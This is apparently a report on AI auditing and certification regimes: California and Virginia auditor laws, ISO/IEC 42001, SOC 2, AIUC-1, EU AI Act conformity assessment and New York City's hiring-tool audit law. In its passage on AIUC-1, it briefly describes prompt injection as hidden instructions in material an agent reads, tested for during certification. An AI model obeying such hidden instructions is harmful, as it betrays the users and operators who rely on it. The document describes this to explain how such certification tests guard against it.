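*Outsider Oversight* may overstate how much AI auditing can learn from other industries. Nearly all the audit systems it surveys have specific standards, such as the federal rules for organic food. AI often has no such standards, so auditors would still face vague criteria if the same institutions were set up for AI. The survey is also mostly limited to the United States. Much of the outside work it praises came from journalists and academics, whose investigations, as the paper acknowledges, are not conventionally audits. These investigations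 can prove that a system harms someone, but certifying that it meets a standard requires agreed criteria and a check of every one.

Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that a permanent body should write and update the methods AI auditors use, because separate standards would multiply, contradict one another and fall behind the technology. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that certify AI management systems, covers only part of that job. A useful comparison is the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, created as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms of 2002. It decides who may perform these audits, investigates misconduct and sets fines.

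A board could make results more comparable and change a test when developers learn to game it. But people with the necessary expertise often work for AI companies or hope to, so the board might write standards that its members' employers can easily meet. Frequent changes to the tests would also make results harder to compare from year to year. The accounting reforms did not settle the issue of payment either. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A decade later, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

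### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, and Virginia had ordered a study that spring. All three measures do less than some descriptions suggest.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A public register of AI auditors | A state designation for expert auditors | A study |
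| Main date | Register and ban on unregistered audits by 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
| Who must take part | Anyone who offers or conducts a "covered" audit | Nobody has to hire a designated auditor | No auditor or developer |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, if the payment is reasonable | Yes, at market rates that don't depend on the result | Not addressed |

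The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars unregistered people from offering or conducting an AI audit only if it examines internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. A company could still hire an unregistered firm for a voluntary bias test unconnected with any legal duty, and that firm could call itself an AI auditor. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, describes the ban more broadly, as applying to AI audits in general.

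To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of its services and its standard procedures, from which it may remove trade secrets. Unlike a medical licence, registration requires no exam, and the state must publish a notice that it is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must assign staff with the right expertise, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules from the register after giving them a chance to fix or contest the problem.

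The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors may not assess their own work or take on a client when another financial or business interest would reasonably impair their judgement. A firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted law only forbids individuals to seek or accept one while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

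Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules largely by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest. But it also means relying on their general professional duty of competence, even though the work may require someone who can test a language model.

Under AB 1405, the auditor has to give the client a report that covers the results, the basis for them, possible remedies and anything the auditor could not assess. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

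SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditor, the "independent verification organisation". To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measures. The state will develop the criteria with working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals may catch one another's attempts to skew a standard in their own favour, but they also share an interest in a lenient one. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any developer to be audited.

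The March 2025 version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This could have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. A draft written after the March version would have created a state commission, which GovBuddy's summary still describes, but the enacted law gives the work to an existing agency.

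California's approach resembles Gujarat's old system, which also had qualified auditors, rules of conduct and the threat of removal, but still produced false reports. California adds protection for whistleblowers at audit firms and a way for the public to report misconduct. But the audited company can still choose and pay the auditor, and neither law provides for random assignment or routine repeat tests. SB 813 sensibly bans payments that depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The state could use its rule-making powers under AB 1405 to add more independence standards before registration begins in 2029.

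More requirements may follow. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". According to ML Strategies, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress from June 2026 would require frontier model developers to obtain audits from designated verification organisations. It would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

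Virginia's HB 797, as enacted in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework, so the Transparency Coalition is wrong to describe the bill as an order to recommend licensing legislation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had opposed the bill because it saw it as a mandatory verification regime without clear evidence that it would improve safety. The objection to mandatory verification doesn't apply to the enacted study, but the one about evidence is reasonable. The act lists six matters for the commission to consider, including whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a framework would cost, but not who should choose and pay the verifier.

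## How is an AI certificate issued, and what does it certify?

Auditors on California's new register don't have to pass an exam, and they use their own procedures. Firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 follow much more detailed rules on what their auditors must know, how long an audit takes and who decides the result. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, which sets out how an organisation makes policies, assigns duties and reviews its work on AI. Suppose the vendor of the housing tool wants a certificate because a city has made one a condition of its contract.

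### From scope to certificate

The vendor first chooses the scope, the part of its business that the certificate will cover. The "organisation" can be a single department, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. The vendor could certify the team that runs its customer-service chatbot, leave out the team that builds the housing tool, and still hold a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

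Next, the vendor assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and chooses controls to address them. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the stages of an AI system's life. The vendor records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for including or excluding each control. One control calls for the vendor to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and by what criteria, but the standard, like GAO's framework, leaves those criteria to the vendor and sets no pass mark.

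The vendor must also audit its own system and have top management review the results before the certifier begins its audit, which has two stages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, stage 1 reviews the documents and the design of the management system, and stage 2 evaluates how well it operates. In stage 1, the auditors might read a rule that nobody may release a new version of the housing tool without a signed bias test. In stage 2, they would pick some of the past year's releases, ask for the test results and signatures, and interview the engineers.

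ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, classifies gaps, which it calls "nonconformities", as major or minor. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing signature would probably be minor, while a year of releases with no bias tests would be major. Several minor nonconformities in the same area can also add up to a major one.

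Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the vendor has fixed any major gap and its cause. If it can't do so within six months after stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor gap, the certifier only has to accept the vendor's plan to fix it. A vendor can therefore receive its certificate with known minor gaps still open, and a buyer who sees only the certificate won't learn about them.

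Someone who was not on the audit team makes the final decision. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Surveillance audits are shorter and do not have to recheck every requirement.

### A certified company can have a bad model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the vendor's management system. Suppose the housing tool ranks applicants with disabilities too low. If the vendor's own tests showed this and nobody acted, a competent stage 2 auditor should notice. If the vendor never compared those applicants with others, the auditor could question its risk assessment, but might accept the explanation that customers don't supply disability data. The standard doesn't require the auditor to run applications through the tool and look at the ranks.

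Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that could suggest the product itself conforms. This rule is easy to apply to a box of light bulbs but harder to apply to software, because vendors advertise on web pages, where a badge at the foot may sit a few centimetres below a product description.

A certificate may not reflect much experience of running AI. According to the AIQI Consortium, a new company that is not yet fully operational may be able to get one if it can produce evidence of suitable procedures, policies and governance. An auditor can judge how these are designed, but will have few releases, complaints or incidents from which to judge how they work in practice. The consortium also knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with keeping a model's performance consistent through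 retraining. Even an established vendor therefore has to decide largely for itself how much a new version may differ from the old one.

### Who checks the certifier

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers in many fields, from food safety to information security. It bars a certifier from consulting on a management system that it certifies. It also identifies fees from the audited company as a threat to the certifier's impartiality, but allows them.

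ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general standard with requirements specific to AI. It is intended for certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them (ISO, 2025). It covers conflicts of interest, remote audits and sampling across several sites, and sets separate requirements for general and specialised technical competence. According to BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, the standard specifies the expertise needed for each role because the market is new.

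A binding annex covers audit time, and the annex after it gives worked examples. Certifiers compete for clients and can easily lower their price by cutting a day from the audit, so rules on minimum time probably protect quality as much as rules on competence do. The AIQI Consortium lists the size, complexity and maturity of the management system among the factors that determine how many days an audit takes.

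These rules were published about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. BSI says certifiers must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to gain accreditation for this work, but some issued certificates before it existed. A certificate from early 2025 could remain valid until early 2028 even though its initial audit predates the AI-specific rules. Its later surveillance audits should follow them.

Accreditation bodies enforce both standards. They examine a certifier's files and staff, and accompany its auditors on client visits, which the industry calls witness audits. ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the UK accredit BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Accreditation is optional in most markets, and an unaccredited firm can sell what it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A buyer can look up the certifier on the accreditation body's website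 in a few minutes and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO notes that certifiers can also use ISO/IEC 42006 in schemes that certify AI products, processes or services. A product scheme would still need to get its criteria for the product, such as a maximum error rate, from another source.

### Adding tests of the agent

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, announced a joint offering that includes tests of AI systems. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which companies have used for years, with AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

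In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems against criteria set by the AICPA. The result is a report with the accountant's opinion, not a certificate, so the common phrase "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Security is always part of the examination, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The AICPA is revising the criteria and opened a consultation on the changes in October (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The city could learn from a good SOC 2 report that the vendor controls who can open applicants' files, which is important, but it would learn almost nothing about the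 ranks.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes AIUC-1 as a framework of more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. It covers some risks that SOC 2 does not, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an accredited audit firm such as Schellman collects evidence on the vendor's controls and writes the report.

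Fin, a certified vendor, states in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months and that AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. This is better than a yearly check, because an agent can change a great deal in a year. However, a vendor that switches to a new underlying model the day after a test could still operate for almost three months before the next one.

The accounting firm KPMG, for example, already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it obtained AIUC-1 certification in August for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff by voice to collect their expertise (KPMG, 2026). The agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false statements and prompt injection. That number is hard to interpret without the number of failures and the pass mark. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how often the agent fails in daily use, because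 testers choose attacks they expect to work. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

AIUC-1's governance is weaker than its testing. Zeltser points out that the framework does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data to include. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and society. AIUC also writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, adds that AIUC's team assesses a client's gaps and helps fix them before the audit. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not give its client that kind of help.

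AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument has some merit, since an ordinary certifier has no such stake. However, the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures and harms that the policy covers. An agent that treats housing applicants unfairly might never lead to a claim if the applicants don't know what happened.

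Audit firms also enter the AIUC-1 scheme differently. Sensiba announced provisional accreditation while its witness audit was still under way. BSI answers to national accreditation bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and to AIUC for its AIUC-1 audits. The AICPA's involvement brings professional rules to the SOC 2 half of the joint offering and may eventually bring more outside scrutiny to the other half.

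### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for each high-risk system, rather than for the company as a whole. The table shows the postponed dates and the assessment routes in the 2024 text, which the July 2026 amendment partly changed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

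| High-risk system | Who assesses it under the 2024 text | When the duties now begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
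| Biometrics, if such standards don't exist or the provider applied them only in part | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then cites them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. For biometric systems, following a harmonised standard can also remove the need for a notified body, as the table shows.

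ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption, although vendors sometimes market it as preparation for the Act. According to the AIQI Consortium, the standard is about an organisation's practices, while the Act is about individual AI systems and product safety. The Act does require providers to have a quality management system, but European standards bodies drafted a separate standard for that, prEN 18286.

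A provider that assesses its own system finishes the procedure by signing a declaration of conformity and applying a CE mark to the system, and it receives no certificate. A false declaration can lead to penalties, so the declaration carries more weight than an advertisement.

A notified body has much stronger powers than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. It examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation for the specific AI system. It can access the training and test data, ask for more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters. For the listed uses, its certificate lasts up to four years. The provider needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the system, unless it planned the changes and documented them in the first assessment.

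These powers will be of little use without enough notified bodies to exercise them. In an undated FAQ, the AIQI Consortium wrote that it knew of no notified body under the Act, because most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate them. The postponement gives member states more time. It also means that a vendor who advertises a high-risk system as "AI Act certified" before December 2027 is claiming something the law does not yet require. For most listed uses, compliance will never involve a certificate.

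### A certified factory and a dangerous product

The AI Act takes its CE marks and notified bodies from EU product law, which failed notoriously in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). This French company made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women. Under the medical devices directive of the time, the notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and the design of the implants, which specified an approved medical silicone. PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead, and its founder later admitted telling staff to hide this from the inspectors.

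TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went out of business.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the inspectors would have noticed the wrong silicone if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible problem with a device had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, and left national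 law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate them. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The PIP case shows that an auditor can check a company's paperwork for ten years without learning what is in the product, though the fraud was deliberate and so is not evidence that certified quality systems usually fail. In AI, the equivalent of the silicone is the model that answers users. A vendor could show its auditors the records for a carefully tested version while running a different one to save on computing costs. An auditor could check for this in much the way Schmitt suggested, by comparing the documented version with server logs and cloud bills, and by sending the live system some of the test cases to see whether the answers match.

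The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The AI Act provides for periodic audits and lets notified bodies run extra tests during them, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. The omission is strange, because a model is easier to swap than the contents of an implant.

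### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argued in the German Marshall Fund's 2022 *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a bad audit is "at best meaningless" and at worst excuses the harm it should prevent. They argued that because algorithmic audits have no agreed standards, outsiders can't easily tell a demanding audit from an empty one. A company gets credit for having had an audit, so it can buy an easy one and use it to deflect criticism. Goodman and Trehu call this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

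When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. These closely resemble ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and they measure the company against its own goals. One of Google's assessments suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor may well have answered every question correctly. A management system certificate has the same weakness wherever the company sets its own criteria.

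Their longest example involves a different kind of failure. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The 89-page final report, published in 2020, severely criticised the company. But Facebook was not obliged to act on it, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors wanted. ISO/IEC 42001 gives companies a stronger reason to act, because they can lose their certificate if they ignore a major nonconformity.

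Goodman and Trehu make a good case that weak audits happen and that companies benefit from them. They have less evidence that a weak audit is worse than no audit. Their examples don't show whether regulators, customers or journalists looked less closely at a company because it had passed an audit, and in Google's case the courts clearly continued to scrutinize the company.

Defenders of management systems can reply that certification makes later testing and correction possible, even though it was never supposed to prove that a model is safe. Suppose a disability charity discovers the problem with the housing tool. A vendor with a working management system can identify which version ranked which applicants and has someone with the authority to stop the next release. An auditor will also come back within a year to ask what the vendor did about the complaint. Without such a system, the charity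 might get only a reply from customer service. The Department of Homeland Security had this kind of problem with its tool for finding personal information. The developers had left, and nobody could say what data they had used.

This reply is convincing about correcting problems but weaker on finding them. The charity found the problem here, and a vendor can run an orderly management system for years without a test that would have revealed the low ranks. The reply also doesn't address Goodman and Trehu's main concern, which is how outsiders read the certificate. A vendor might get better at fixing mistakes because of ISO/IEC 42001 while its customers wrongly believe that someone has checked the product.

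### What a buyer can infer

| Document | What the buyer can infer | What the buyer can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Within the stated scope, outside auditors found a working system for managing AI, and they return every year | That the product is within the scope, or that it is accurate or fair |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report with a clean opinion | The controls that the accountant examined worked over the stated period | That the AI's output is correct |
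| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC tested a particular agent against known kinds of attack and failure | That the agent is safe with other tools, data or permissions |
| AI Act declaration after self-assessment | The provider accepts legal responsibility for the claim that the system complies | That anyone outside the company checked |
| Notified body's certificate under the AI Act | An independent body examined this system's documentation and could demand more tests | That the provider still runs the same version, or that the system works equally well everywhere |

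The city should ask for the certificate's scope first, because it matters most. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the city should read the exact wording of the scope and ask to see the statement of applicability and any open nonconformities. The vendor may refuse to share the nonconformities, and a refusal is itself informative. For AIUC-1, Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the warning could also cost the firm some easy sales.

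Asking for both kinds of certificate, as Zeltser suggests, is reasonable because one covers the agent and the other covers the management around it. But neither covers the city's own applicants, and the vendor's tests may have used data from a place with different housing rules, fewer large families or better records of disability. The city could take several hundred applications that experienced caseworkers have already decided, run them through the tool and compare the ranks, especially for the groups it worries about most. It could then require the vendor by contract to give notice of every new version, so that the city can rerun the same cases before caseworkers start using the new version.

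## What happened when a law required audits of hiring tools?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of hiring tools that consists mainly of one calculation. The audit is compulsory, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law is a good test of what a narrow, mandatory audit can achieve, because researchers have since collected the published audits and interviewed auditors, and the state has audited the city's enforcement.

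### Who needs an audit, and who may do it

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

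The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a company that ranks applicants by giving a software score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40% needs an audit, but it wouldn't if the weights were reversed.

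An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't have to pass an exam or hold a licence, and according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions, they don't need the department's approval. The employer can choose and pay the auditor, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs under the old system there.

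The published summary must include the audit date, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who move forward) divided by that of the most-selected group. In one of the rule's examples, a résumé screener advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by every combination of the two, for a total of 23 in a full audit.

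US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. According to the department's FAQ, the law requires no action on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. In another example from the department's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

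Small groups make the ratios unstable. The culture-fit example includes only 12 Asian women. Three of them scored above the median, and if three more had, their ratio would have doubled to 0.67. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but it mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

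For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but 16 of the top 20 are men. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.25.

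### How pooled data can hide a disparity

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers do this:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 250 of 500 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, with B worse off |
| Employer 2 | 100 of 500 (20%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 0.57, with A worse off |
| Pooled | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 205 of 600 (34%) | 0.98 |

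Each employer's ratio is far below 0.8, but the disparities run in opposite directions and almost cancel out when pooled. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists at neither employer. If one employer selects half of all its applicants and another selects a tenth, and group A mostly applies to the first, the pooled figures will make the tool look biased against group B.

The city's rule lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and according to the FAQ, the contributing companies need not have hired for the same type of job. An employer with three years of data, enough for its own audit, may still use a pooled one. Employer 1 could therefore comply with the law by publishing 0.98, and a rejected applicant from group B would have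 no way to learn about the 0.60.

Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a useful calculation, and new users, which have no data at all. The city could still allow it but require any employer with enough data to publish its own ratios next to the pooled ones.

Pooling probably affects real audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to contain results from the same analyses. They couldn't determine why, but pooled data is a plausible explanation. They often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit had used.

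### Looking for the audits

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its use falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it has hidden or posted somewhere obscure. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they don't know how many employers should have posted an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to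 the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer sent by email.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8. This could mean the tools were fair, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with bad results kept them private. In related interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove selective publication.

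### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier figure of nine in 386, or 2.3%, is the share of individual ratios below 0.8, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 42% of full audits, with 23 ratios each, would contain at least one.

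Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. In the rule's résumé example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it advanced them all, Black applicants would become the most-selected group.

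Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which they recognise is unlikely. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the rest.

An auditor may use "test data" if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. The department's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. In one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores could not show how the tool treats anyone. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

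### What auditors said about the work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024). Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well.

Auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the data, and some resisted sharing it or had non-disclosure agreements that restricted sharing. One auditor said that the city's guidance barely covers sampling, so a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The department forbids auditors to infer people's race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors still did so from names. One client with no data on gender had assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female.

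The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some both audited clients and advised them on fixing problems, while others thought that doing both would compromise their independence. According to the interviews, another department of the same employer conducted some early audits, although the city's rule plainly forbids this.

Many of the interviewees sell audits or related services, so they stand to gain from a stricter law. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public consultation on the city's rule. The interviewees' accounts of poor data are still fairly credible, because they reflect badly on their own trade.

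### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls the state's auditors made to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

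The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. They found at least 17 problems, while the department had found one. The problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

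The difference between one and 17 is good evidence that the department's review was superficial. However, the 17 are potential violations, and several may involve the same company. All 32 companies had published something, so neither review covered employers that posted nothing, and the worst violations could be among those employers.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had identified, which look like some of the most useful recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect more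 structured enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

### Why the law produced so little

Much of the shortage of audits is probably due to employers being free to decide whether the law covers them. Coverage depends on how much weight a company gives to a score, which outsiders can't see. Some employers don't use these tools, so it is hard to know how much of the shortage this freedom explains. Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should instead cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, so that the same software would need an audit whichever employer used it.

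The department relies on complaints to enforce the law and asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but applicants may not know that an employer used a tool unless it sent the required notice. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that follows part of it. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed, which would mean the department chose to wait for complaints. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't mention complaints.

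Employers may also have a financial reason not to publish, because a posted ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for ignoring the law, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The true maximum penalty may be higher, because each failure to notify a candidate counts as a separate violation, but it matters little if the city rarely imposes penalties. Their argument dates from 2024 and depends partly on how actively federal agencies pursue discrimination cases.

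The narrow metric makes the audits less useful, though it doesn't explain why there are so few. The law doesn't require any test for bias by age or disability. In 2023, an employer settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, which Wright and colleagues describe as the first US case on algorithmic hiring bias. That software could have had excellent ratios for race and sex.

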